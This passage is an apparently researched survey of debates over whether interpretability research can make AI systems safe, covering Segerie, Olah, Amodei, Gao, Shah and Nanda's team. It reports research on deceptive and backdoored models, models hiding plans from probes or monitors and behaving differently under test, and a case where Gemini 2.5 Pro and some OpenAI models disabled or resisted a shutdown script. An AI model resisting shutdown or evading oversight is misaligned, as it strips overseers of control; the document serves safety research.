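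Segerie adds that a model's dangerous properties are high-level abilities such as hacking, flattery or situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). Situational awareness probably draws on features for the date, the place and what the user needs. Each of these features is harmless and useful, and removing them would make the model less competitive. He also cites the deep deceptiveness argument that a system can deceive people even if no single part of it is dangerous, because the deception comes from how the parts and the environment interact.

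Some of the thinking may happen outside the model. In an example that Segerie borrows, a system follows a recipe book. The model's features would show that it reads and follows instructions, but the plan would be in the book. The same would hold for an AI agent that takes its next steps from a web page or its own notes.

Circuits are the natural answer to the objection about combinations, but they make the list much longer. Spending one minute on each of the 12 million working features in the largest dictionary would take one person about a hundred working years, which a large company could afford. But those features form 72 trillion pairs, and at one second a pair the same person would need more than two million years. Most pairs are presumably unrelated, so the real task is smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

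Olah hopes that structure among a model's features will make the task manageable. Features often come in families that vary along some dimension, such as neurons in vision models that detect the same shape at different angles. A small language model studied at Anthropic had neurons that each seemed to respond to one token in one language, which suggests a family with two variables. Someone who understands the family doesn't have to study each member, just as people can understand a large database without reading every record. Olah also hopes that related features are more strongly connected to one another than to the rest, so that a map of the connections would group them. He hopes too that different models share many features, so that work on one model applies to others. Most of his evidence comes from vision models, as he admits, because superposition has made such structure hard to find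 in language models.

The other way to save labour is to have AI systems do the judging. Olah accepts that this may be necessary, but he would prefer an approach that people can carry out themselves. If an AI system audits other AI systems, people need a reason to trust the auditor. He expects many ways around this problem to make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods, so it would no longer be an independent check. He can imagine a compromise in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts.

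Segerie also points to vision models, whose neurons researchers had already been labelling automatically for years. He argues that most of these neurons were hard to describe simply and that the labels did not change how anyone made vision systems safer. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because those projects mostly labelled neurons, which Templeton and colleagues later found much harder to interpret than an autoencoder's features. But his point that nobody used the labels doesn't depend on how good they were.

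### Amodei's scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic, which he heads, aimed by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In the longer run, he wants a check-up for AI models, similar to a brain scan, with a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that users could exploit. Developers would use it as doctors use scans, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check again. He would bet strongly that interpretability will make this possible within five to ten years.

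This is a more modest goal than a certificate. A scan that finds each problem with probability 0.9 would find all of ten independent problems only about a third of the time, so a developer could treat a clean result as good evidence but not as proof. The scan also doesn't need a complete list of features, which would be hard to compile. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and the 30 million or so that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be about 3% of a billion.

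Amodei concedes that knowing every concept and circuit in a model would not be enough by itself. He recommends practice in finding faults. At Anthropic, one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several of them found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also thinks it is too early to require interpretability scans by law, because it isn't clear what companies would have to do.

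Amodei's estimate of five to ten years from 2025 puts the scan in 2030 to 2035, but he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He proposes that democracies use export controls on chips to gain a lead of a year or two and use part of it for interpretability. If the powerful systems came in 2027, even a full two years' delay would end before 2030. Amodei anticipates this objection and argues that the race is not all or nothing, since each advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. That is a sound argument for the work, but it gives much less support to the idea that people could rely on the scan when they most need it.

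### Gao's debugger

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. By then some teams, including Google DeepMind's, had turned to more practical goals. Gao thinks the research can be useful before that understanding is complete.

Gao compares understanding a network's mechanisms to using a debugger. A programmer looking for a fault can add lines that print a few values, run the program, and guess at the cause, but each run gives only a little information and the programmer may draw the wrong conclusions. With a debugger, the programmer can inspect the running program directly and often discovers several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help in the same way when a model's outward behaviour cannot settle a question, such as whether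 the model is scheming.

He also expects methods based on understanding to last longer. Future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. A software fix found by switching settings until the error disappears has the same problem. If researchers know why a method works, they can tell which changes would break it.

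Gao argues that the effort to fully understand models has a way to measure progress, which ambitious projects often lack. To test explanations of features, researchers replace the model's activations with those predicted from a written explanation of each feature, then check whether the model still performs as well. To test explanations of circuits, they use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to stricter ones. Gao takes the zero scores as a sign that the field has room to improve. They also show how far anyone is from certifying a model safe, which would require a near-perfect score.

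He cites two circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is a better next word than "John". The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for over 1,500 in all. The researchers did not try to explain the model's other main type of component and, as Segerie noted, they left open why the model considers those two names at all.

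Gao and his colleagues have since found circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity that need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. They trained new models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each part connects to few others. Most of the circuits are simple enough for a person to understand fully in a day. The team also used a slightly stricter test. They switched off everything outside the circuit by setting it to its average value over all kinds of training text, because an average over the task's own sentences would have leaked information about the task, such as the fact that a name comes next.

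Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied GPT-2, an existing model. He guesses that the method could be extended to existing models, perhaps by tying a small part of one to a sparse model. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Because the test uses training text, a circuit could pass it and still omit the detector for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in that text.

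Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He thinks it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He grants that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks it is worth attempting because success would be very valuable.

Segerie concluded that rewriting GPT-4 as a readable, modular program would be dangerous, because anyone who could read the program could also improve it. Gao's essay does not address this objection.

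### Shah's objection and the smallest models

In a comment on Gao's essay, Rohin Shah considered possible meanings of "ambitious". If it means that a person could answer any question about an AI system, he thinks the goal is out of reach, because AI systems inherit much of the world's detail and nobody can hold all of it in mind. Having plenty of time for each question doesn't solve the problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that no structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, and that again requires all the detail.

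Good approximate arguments might still make the answers much more reliable than pragmatic methods do. Shah used to be more hopeful about this, but he now thinks that the way networks work makes it hard in practice as well as in theory. When researchers disable one component, others sometimes compensate, so an important component looks irrelevant. Some attention heads make the model less likely to give the answer that its other components support. Shah also sees no reason to call the work anything other than pragmatic interpretability if it now aims only for approximate arguments.

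He objects mostly to the goal. He likes most of the projects on Gao's list and wants them to continue, partly because they are more likely to work on very different future systems. He suspects that he and Gao would largely agree on what to do. The clearest remaining difference is what each side would measure. A pragmatic researcher can stop when a tool solves the problem at hand, whereas Gao's metrics count whatever the explanation leaves out as a failure. This matters for certification because a hidden goal would probably be in the part left out.

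Another commenter made a case for ambitious interpretability that doesn't depend on understanding a model completely. The commenter argued that internal warning signs are of limited use because models under training pressure may learn to hide them. Understanding why a sign appeared would let researchers correct the cause, and might be harder for a model to evade. The commenter considered an ambitious project promising if it could produce results after ten years of work with a lot of help from AI. Anyone who expects powerful AI within two or three years will find such a project unpromising.

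A third commenter proposed returning to single-layer toy models and explaining them completely before moving on to two layers and then four. Work at that scale is a useful test of the ambitious view, because researchers can't blame failure on having too many features to find. In January 2026 a collection called *AlgZoo* appeared, subtitled "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters". GPT-1, by comparison, has about 117 million. If researchers cannot yet fully explain networks as small as those in *AlgZoo*, they need more than additional computing power and larger dictionaries.

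## The view that other methods would do more for safety

Even people who think interpretability could make AI safer may doubt that it deserves so many researchers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety at bootcamps, made this case in August 2023 in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*. He argued that other methods would probably do better at whatever people hope to do with interpretability. He added that one activity cannot serve many goals well, that successful interpretability might do harm, and that too many junior researchers were choosing it.

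Segerie warned readers that he had leaned towards overly strong claims so that people would dispute precise points, and that he had attacked some ideas that nobody held. He also thought that some researchers should keep working on interpretability. To refute him, critics therefore have to show that interpretability is worth the time researchers spend on it, not just that it has some use.

### Judging methods by engineering tasks

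Segerie began by rereading a series of twelve posts by Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT. Casper, writing as scasper (2023), in *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, saw a wide gap between interpretability research and engineering practice. He considers AI safety an engineering problem at its core, so he wants researchers to judge an interpretability tool by what it helps an engineer do, and to compare it with every other tool for the same job. A good explanation of a model should let people do at least one of three things:

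- predict how the model will handle unusual inputs
- change what it does through a targeted edit
- replace it with a simpler program that does the same work

Casper thought most research fell short of this because researchers picked easy tasks and trusted their intuition about the results. One of his examples is the circuit in GPT-2 that completes the sentence about Mary and John. According to the researchers who found it in 2022, the model lists the names so far, drops any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. Casper tried a story that names Charlie twice, in which Alice reminds Bob of Charlie's birthday and Bob then hands over a present. The rule gives "Alice", the only name that occurs once, but GPT-2 correctly gives "Charlie". The circuit explains the sentences the researchers chose, but something else in the model handles this one.

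He also asked readers how impressed they would be if circuit researchers had repaired a biased classifier by disabling neurons, or rediscovered a fault planted in a network. Other researchers had already done both by other means, and few people in AI safety had been excited. In an interview with Filan (2023), Casper discussed a benchmark he helped build to test whether interpretability tools can find Trojans (backdoors). He sees finding a Trojan as technically close to finding deceptive alignment, since in both cases a trigger that developers are unlikely to come across sets off the bad behaviour.

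Segerie also pointed out that, as far as the public knew, no company had used an interpretability technique in a leading product such as ChatGPT. The image generator Stable Diffusion blocked forbidden pictures by a crude method, comparing each image's embedding (a list of numbers that summarises it) with the embeddings of taboo concepts. Segerie took this as a sign that interpretability had nothing more convenient to offer. This is weaker evidence about interpretability's usefulness for detecting deception, because companies had no product that needed to detect it.

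In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a Stanford interpretability researcher, defends the field's practical record. He points to a 2013 method for visualising networks that led to a state-of-the-art image classifier, and to the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for language models. But he concedes that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. Developers noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, as far as the public knows without finding a circuit behind it.

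Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working. Segerie's view of the present is similar, but the two disagree about how much to invest in preparing for that time.

### Predicting future systems

Nanda's example of forecasting was the sudden appearance of induction heads during training. Segerie answered that behavioural tests had already revealed the sudden improvement in the model's abilities. Researchers measured the model's loss throughout training and tested whether it could copy random sequences of tokens, which it could not do at first but later learned to do. In Segerie's view, interpretability added only that induction heads appeared at the same time.

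Segerie also pointed to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Researchers observed this before they looked inside networks for an explanation. He asked readers for counterexamples. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could not spell words in its pictures, but about two months later Google's Imagen could, so nobody had needed to work out what was wrong inside DALL-E 2. He thought anyone curious about future systems should read the papers from the main machine learning conferences.

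In these cases, the explanations came late. A mechanism found late could still help researchers forecast, for instance, whether a bigger model will make the same jump earlier in training, but Segerie argued that nobody had yet made such a forecast.

### Auditing for deception

Segerie thinks finding deception is the main reason people give for doing interpretability. Nanda had thought that looking at random parts of a model might be enough to find it, but Segerie could not see how learning why GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John" would reveal anything about deception. He cites Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only levels seven and eight offer some way to fight deception. By his count, researchers had reached level two and had already found negative results at level four.

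He also quotes Hubinger on why an inspection may find no deceptive thoughts. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but it may still seize power when the chance comes.

Segerie wrote that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, it would probably have found it by ordinary prompting. He recommended other ways to study the problem, such as checking a model's answers for consistency, building small deceptive models on purpose, and watching for the abilities that deception requires, such as pursuing long-term goals. Above all, he wanted to prevent the problem. He expected the first AI systems capable of a takeover to do much of their planning in written English, which people could read. Fabien Roger, who had set out this idea, gave it a 20% chance of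 being right, while Segerie put it nearer 60%. Segerie urged developers to keep models planning this way by training them to reason in small, explicit steps.

Hubinger replied that he had called it very hard to detect and discourage deception with interpretability, but that he thought it even harder without it. A model doesn't have to write its deceptive plans legibly, and if developers train it not to write them at all, it may get better at hiding them. Training a model against a probe can have the same effect, so relying on readable reasoning doesn't avoid the problem that Segerie raises against interpretability. Hubinger also expected that people would need interpretability to build good safety tests.

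In an appendix, Segerie warns about adversarial training, one of the alternatives he favours, in which people look for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them. The research organisation Redwood Research tried this on a classifier meant to catch descriptions of injuries. On ordinary test data, the share it missed fell by a factor of about 800, from 2.5% to 0.003%. But the average time people needed to fool it with a rewriting tool only doubled, from 13 minutes to 26. An alternative can also look much better in ordinary tests than it does against a determined opponent.

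*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, addresses the more theoretical worry that a capable model could hide deception so well that no tool would ever find it. The reply grants that this is possible in principle, because a network has room for behaviour that is as hard to detect as a strong cipher is to break. But it expresses doubt that training would produce such a network, since training finds only the kinds of algorithm that a network can learn step by step. It compares this with software, where no method can prove things about every possible program but engineers do prove things about real ones, including versions of the Linux kernel. It presents this account as plausible but does not claim that it is likely.

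### What a finished explanation would look like

Segerie asks what successful reverse engineering would give researchers. One possibility is a readable program with GPT-4's abilities, which he considers dangerous in itself. Another is an explanation in ordinary language, but he can't tell whether it should cover each token, sentence or paragraph. A map of the model's abilities would show that it can write code and hack, which ordinary tests already show. Circuit diagrams are hard to follow even for very small models. In one project on induction in a two-layer model, researchers revised their hypothesis four times to recover 86% of the model's performance, and did not expect to find an explanation that people could fully understand.

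One of Segerie's readers estimated that a useful explanation could be at most about a thousand times shorter than the model it explains, because human concepts can compress only so much. By that estimate, an explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would be at least 100 million words long, or 200,000 pages.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* offers a way around this length. An engineer can judge whether a bridge will stand without knowing how the atoms in its steel vibrate, because only a few large-scale quantities, such as heat and strain, connect the two levels. If neural networks have a similar separation between levels, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and a tool could check each token for the handful of large-scale behaviours active at that point. Nobody has shown that networks have this separation. The author says proving it may be hard, but that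 a safety technique could work even if it relied on an unproven assumption.

Segerie did like two ideas that use a model's internals without requiring a full understanding of them. One is to find the part of a model that represents its goal and put a better goal there. Researchers had done something similar with a maze-solving network. Segerie doubted that steering vectors could do the same for deception. If someone adds the difference between a model's activations on a joyful prompt and a sad one to a deceptive model, the result may be a joyful deceptive model.

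The other idea is latent adversarial training, which he called the only end goal he was "kind of excited about". People find it hard to write realistic inputs that trigger a rare failure, so this method disturbs the activations directly. If x is the activation vector and δ a disturbance of size at most ε, training minimises

the average over inputs of max L(x + δ), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is large when the model behaves badly. The model learns to behave well even under the worst small disturbance. Segerie pointed out that this is no guarantee, because the state in which the model turns deceptive may lie further than ε from anything seen in training. Developers would also have to choose ε and the other settings correctly at the first attempt, since repeated trials on a powerful deceptive model would be dangerous.

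### Learning from a model's internals

Segerie describes Olah's microscope as a model that people run only halfway, to read its activations. He thinks nearly every economic incentive works against it, because companies earn more from systems that act. He also thinks it would teach people little.

His evidence is a study of DeepMind's AlphaZero that used probes to find out which chess concepts the network had learned. The researchers gained no new insight into chess, but they tested only for concepts that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, already used. The study is therefore a weak test of the microscope, because it could not have found new concepts. His comparison with Go is more convincing. Human players have learned a great deal from Go programs by watching them play, not by reading their weights.

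Segerie also considers where new knowledge could come from. People can already look up facts that are on the internet. If discovering a fact takes experiments or active thinking, the AI system has to be an agent and is no longer a microscope. That leaves facts that nobody has written down but that follow from patterns in the training data. Segerie thinks a model that could extract such facts without exploring would have to be more capable than one that was allowed to explore, and so probably too dangerous to build. He admits that his reasoning is fuzzy and that he is quite uncertain. Olah's hopes rest on these unwritten patterns, and Segerie gives less evidence about them than about the other two kinds of fact.

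### One activity and many goals

Segerie objects that interpretability research pursues too many goals at once. He cites an essay on charity that advises people who want both to feel good and to do good to pursue each separately. By the same rule, he argues, people who want companies to coordinate should work on governance, and people who want safer products should test them.

The rule works when each goal needs its own effort, but less well when one result can serve several goals. If a year of interpretability research advances each of five goals by 0.3 of what a year of specialised work would do for one of them, the total is 1.5, against 1 for the specialist. The specialist achieves more only if the average contribution to each goal is below 0.2. Segerie thinks that most of the contributions are close to zero, so his complaint about too many goals depends on his other objections.

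Segerie favoured only one use of interpretability, which was outreach. It draws technically minded students into AI safety, and he taught ten hours of it in his own classes. Showing people strange failures also helps, such as the odd tokens that make a language model behave bizarrely. So does the network that learned to represent an Othello board, which he used against the claim that language models only parrot their training text. Interpretability only has to be interesting to be useful for outreach, even if it doesn't work, so outreach justifies only a little research. Segerie thought that most of the people it attracted would do better in another field, and he suspected that attractive interpretability articles had also drawn people into making AI more capable.

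### Whether success would do harm

Segerie gives several reasons why interpretability might make matters worse. One is false confidence. Researchers had found that popular methods for showing which pixels an image classifier relies on were often misleading. Segerie had also spent five hours on a paper about attention heads and come away with an exaggerated sense of understanding. Another reason is that safety research can make the development of dangerous systems look respectable, which critics call safety-washing.

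Others shared this worry. In *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (2023), Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, called the work of Olah's team brilliant but thought that, on balance, it was more useful to companies like Anthropic for safety-washing than for reducing existential risk. Casper came to suspect something similar a year later. In early May 2024 he made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, which turned out to be Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he praised its experiments but judged that the paper fell short of his expectations. He began to wonder whether safety-washing explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety did, though one reader's disappointment with a paper is weak evidence about a company's motives.

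The remaining reason is that understanding models can help make them more capable. Work on induction heads helped researchers design better models, and one group sped up a model's output with a method much like the logit lens, a tool for reading a model's provisional guess after each layer. The group did not cite the logit lens, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Potts counts the induction-head designs among interpretability's successes, while Segerie counts them among its harms.

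Segerie argues that interpretability can be useless for safety and still dangerous, because its insights are easier to use for improving capabilities. Developers can measure whether a model has become faster or more accurate, and optimise for it, but they have no clear measure of safety. The same insight would therefore help with capabilities first. This argument is plausible, but if it is right, interpretability should lead to gains in capability, and researchers can check whether it does.

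Shah objected that the argument applies too widely. Any method for building aligned models can help people build more capable ones, and any method that trains against a measure of bad behaviour may teach a model to score well on the measure without behaving better. If these points rule out interpretability, they also rule out nearly all technical alignment research, and Shah suggested that Segerie's title should have attacked alignment instead. Segerie largely agreed. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and said he had chosen interpretability as a narrow topic for practising his writing. He mainly wanted coordination and a culture of safety, with a pause in AI progress if alignment research did not advance significantly.

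The alternative Segerie cared about most was political. Ngo replied that research on coordination is mostly shallow, since it helps people act now without showing them how to act better later. He also complained that Segerie had listed alternatives without arguing for them, and Segerie agreed that he had not yet made the case for governance.

### Junior researchers

Segerie gave figures showing how popular interpretability was with newcomers in 2023. At the end of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, 14 of the 16 projects were about interpretability. One organisation's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. He also blamed himself for steering too many students towards the subject. With so much uncertainty, he thought people should spread out across different subjects.

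A former organiser of ARENA replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and group work, and that participants leaned towards interpretability because interpretability researchers were around. He had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, after other alignment research had made little impression on him. Other readers also thought motivation mattered, because people do good work on problems that excite them, and many of these newcomers would not have gone into governance anyway.

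How much the imbalance harms safety depends on what the newcomers would otherwise have done. If most would have left AI safety, they could not be moved to other safety work, and interpretability brings in people the field would not have had. If most would have worked on testing or policy, Segerie is right about the harm. The figures don't show which is true, although they were enough for Ngo to concede the point about junior researchers.

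### Whether the argument proves too much

Ngo mainly objected to working backwards from a desired use. Besides electricity, he mentioned Galileo, who would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought alignment researchers reason too much from distant goals and too little from questions they can quickly test against reality. When Segerie wrote that he didn't see how a technique could help, Ngo replied that of course nobody would see how until somebody invented it.

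Segerie answered that this argument proves too much, because a supporter of any research direction could say the same. Segerie added that people have limited time, so they have to look at the particular difficulties of each direction. Ngo's test for promising research was whether it has deep problems, fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback, and he thought interpretability had all three. He said that requiring researchers to name uses in advance would have ruled out almost all great science.

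Ngo's test does exclude some research, which answers the objection that his argument would support any research, but the test doesn't single out interpretability. One reader argued that people who want a principled understanding of deep learning should work directly on theories such as the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical account of very wide networks, and use interpretability to find where those theories fail. Ngo replied that a theory also has to connect networks to the real world. Another reader supported him, arguing that theories of this kind would not have predicted that a model trained only on lists of Othello moves would come to represent the board.

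Ngo also objected to Segerie's preference for systems that are safe by design, arguing that designers can build them only if they understand what happens inside networks. A third reader compared this with superconductors. Physicists may fail to explain how a material conducts, and even if they succeed, knowing how it conducts isn't enough to make it cheaply in a factory. Explaining and designing are separate problems, and people sometimes solve the second by trial and error.

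Shah's position is between the two. He treated interpretability as a bet on new abilities, but by the time of his reply he had become keener on testing it on practical tasks, because a researcher who doesn't really understand a model will fail at them. He had also become less excited about explaining circuits by hand, since those projects kept reusing well-established techniques.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that one plausible future in which interpretability works is enough to refute the claim that it fails in almost every possible future. The author describes several such futures, though he considers none of them more than 50% likely. He has the most sympathy for the objection that progress is too slow to track complex behaviour before very advanced AI arrives. He thinks the field resembles physics in the early twentieth century, when physicists had many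 new ways to probe atoms but did not know which results were fundamental. He does not claim that interpretability matters more than testing or politics. His case for "some amount" of fundamental research is compatible with Segerie's view that the number of researchers should be above zero.

### Segerie's review of his own post

Segerie later went back over his post, after seeing what autoencoders had done on Claude 3 Sonnet, and marked each claim with a range for how likely it was to have been right. The main ones were:

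| Segerie's claim in 2023 | Chance he was right | His comment |
|---|---|---|
| People can probably do better without interpretability | 30–70% | Basically right today, perhaps not in future |
| Interpretability predicts future systems badly | Over 90% | Still no reliable predictions |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | Too strong, but audits without it are much simpler |
| It pursues too many goals at once | 30–70% | Less important now |
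| Reverse engineering has no clear way forward | Over 90% | Little progress |
| Redirecting a model through its activations adds little to prompting | 30–70% | Overconfident |
| Latent adversarial training is promising | 70–90% | Looks promising today |
| People will learn little from a model's internals | 70–90% | One amendment, on chess |
| Outreach is its best use | 70–90% | Control and understanding now compete with it |
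| It gives a false sense of control | 70–90% | Generally yes |
| Successful interpretability could be harmful by helping capabilities | 10–30% | Probably wrong |
| Useful results will be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | Generally wrong |
| Junior researchers should spread out more | Over 90% | Training programmes have since diversified |

His objections to enumerative safety came out in between. The success of autoencoders had surprised him, and he admitted that he might have been wrong about whether researchers could list a model's features. But he still saw no way to turn such a list into a safety argument.

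The amendment on chess concerns a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues. They found concepts in AlphaZero's internals that helped explain its strong play and taught them to skilled human players, who learned something useful. Casper had called the study perhaps the most impressive interpretability research so far. It is direct evidence against Segerie's claim that people cannot gain new knowledge by studying a model's internals. Segerie still kept most of the claim, because AlphaZero is an agent that plays games, whereas Olah's plan was to learn from a model that never acts. He also expects general AI systems to teach such concepts directly, which would make the method obsolete for narrow systems like a chess program.

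He backed away most from his claim that interpretability could be harmful. By then he thought that autoencoders would probably not boost capabilities much even if they became useful for safety, and that interpretability made it easier to delete a model's abilities than to add them. He remained unsure whether interpretability had already helped capabilities, and would not have been very surprised if it led to a much more efficient way of training. He also had new evidence that it could create false confidence. According to Casper, the publicity around Anthropic's work had led to a viral claim that researchers would solve interpretability, and at least one policy memo had dismissed AI safety advocates on the grounds that researchers had already solved it.

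His marks are one person's judgement of his own work, and some are out of date. He rated the 2022 GPT-2 circuit as roughly the most interesting one in any language model, and did not account for the circuits that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. His first mark is also lower than his comment suggests, since he wrote that he couldn't name a single mechanistic technique that did better than older methods on a realistic task. But elsewhere in the same review he cited a company that said it had controlled a model more precisely with autoencoder features than with prompts, fine-tuning or steering vectors, though he allowed that this might be a toy example.

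## The view that interpretability should aim at auditing and debugging

By 2025 Neel Nanda, who had compiled the longlist three years earlier, no longer expected interpretability to show that an AI system is safe. In July, while running the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, he explained his change of mind to Robert Wiblin, a podcast host. In Wiblin's summary, the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", because researchers can't overcome the obstacles before competition pushes companies to deploy AI systems at or above human level. Nanda still thought the work worthwhile, but he now gave it a high chance of moderate success instead of a low chance of enormous success.

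Nanda argued against the common view that nobody can trust a neural network without interpreting it and that interpreting it would make it trustworthy. He thinks no branch of safety research can offer that much confidence. One reason, Wiblin suggested, is that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%.

Researchers can also misread what they find. Nanda gives the example of a well-known experiment in which David Bau's research group edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the group had replaced the old fact with a new one. But when someone told such a model that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it answered "Rome". The edit had apparently added an association strong enough to override other facts. This matters for safety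 because a developer who thinks they have deleted a model's knowledge of bioweapons may only have suppressed it, and anyone with full control of the model can undo that fairly easily.

Nanda therefore wants developers to layer several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. Layers help most when they fail on different cases. Suppose a probe misses 40% of deceptive acts, and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 12% of the acts get past both. If the probe catches only acts that the monitor would have caught, 30% get past both. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called simple and boring.

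### Why the Google DeepMind team changed course

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, turns out well. It measures progress by results on today's models.

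Part of the reason is that researchers have more to study. They had worried for years about models that recognise a test and behave better during it, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of this. They have also become better at building model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, such as a hidden goal, so that researchers can check whether a method finds it.

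The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Its sparse autoencoders still had a large reconstruction error that showed no sign of going away. Larger dictionaries kept finding new concepts in what had been error, so the error was not just interference from superposition. Models built to be interpretable from the start showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the leading ones. The team suspects that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. It thinks researchers have succeeded with the legible part but made little progress on the rest.

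Models that reason at length before answering create a further difficulty, which Google DeepMind discusses in a companion post on research areas. Most circuit analysis covers one forward pass, the run through the layers that produces one token. A model with 50 layers can do about 100 sequential steps of computation in one pass. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each pass builds on the earlier ones, so the computation can reach about 100,000 sequential steps.

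Suppose such a model is solving a maths problem. It writes 50 sentences of a wrong approach, stops with "Wait", finds the mistake and tries something else. After 40 more sentences it reaches the right answer, which it then checks and repeats. The forward pass that produces the final answer probably just copies it from the reasoning, and the pass that first produced the answer may only have combined the last two sentences of working. The hard part may have been doubting the first approach or choosing a new one. Researchers can't easily test this by editing the reasoning. If they keep the rest of the text fixed, the model is continuing from text it would not have written. If they let it write the rest again, it will probably take a completely different approach, which makes the two runs hard to compare.

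One answer is to study the distribution of outcomes. Researchers supervised by the team let a model finish a problem 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and estimate the sentence's importance as

P(right answer | reasoning up to and including the sentence) − P(right answer | reasoning before it)

If the model succeeds in 35 of 100 runs started just before "Wait" and 80 of 100 started just after it, that word raised its chance of success by 0.45. This procedure does not require access to the model's activations. Researchers can then examine the important sentences with other tools.

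The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, and doesn't claim that it is useless or should stop. It can't rule out that the work would succeed with enough time and investment, but thinks that an additional interpretability researcher would probably do more good with the pragmatic approach. It also wants people to judge ambitious projects by what they achieve on tasks instead of by how small the reconstruction error is. Leo Gao's defence of full understanding, published four days later, relies on metrics of the kind the team distrusts.

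The team holds this position partly because it thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough to make work that pays off in that period especially valuable. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years in any case. Even if AGI is 20 years away, the team expects research with frequent feedback to progress faster than research without it.

### From a safety goal to a measurable task

A focused project begins with a theory of how the work would help AGI go well. The researchers use this theory to derive what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would bring people closer to being prepared. One such goal is stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Since nobody can experiment on future models, the researchers choose a proxy task on a current one, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it. If success on the task wouldn't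 make them believe they were closer to the North Star, they need another task.

They then try the simplest methods, including ones that don't use the model's internals. They can change the prompt, train a probe, steer the model, or read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). They develop more complicated methods only if these fail.

An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how short such a project can be. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and had been told it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even in some runs where it had been asked to allow the shutdown. Nanda thought this might be real resistance. His colleague read the model's reasoning and found that it was trying to follow its original instruction to finish the problems. When he added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the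 model always complied, and the team stopped there. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation fits Gemini in this setting but may not apply to other models.

Some projects start from curiosity instead. The team allows this but recommends choosing a setting that resembles future systems in some important way and setting a time limit, which is about two weeks for its own work. When the time is up, the researchers look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they either extend the deadline once or move on.

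In one such project, researchers studied what training adds when it turns an ordinary language model into one that reasons at length. They compared the two models' predictions token by token and found that they differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When the ordinary model had to continue from "Wait", it was fairly good at going back and correcting itself. This suggested that it already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, the researchers let the ordinary model write everything and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The researchers thought of this test only after making the discovery, an order the team considers acceptable.

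### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

The team's main example of a focused project concerns fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on narrower data. Sometimes all of that data contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For instance, a capable model might notice that it is in a training environment and learn to behave well only there.

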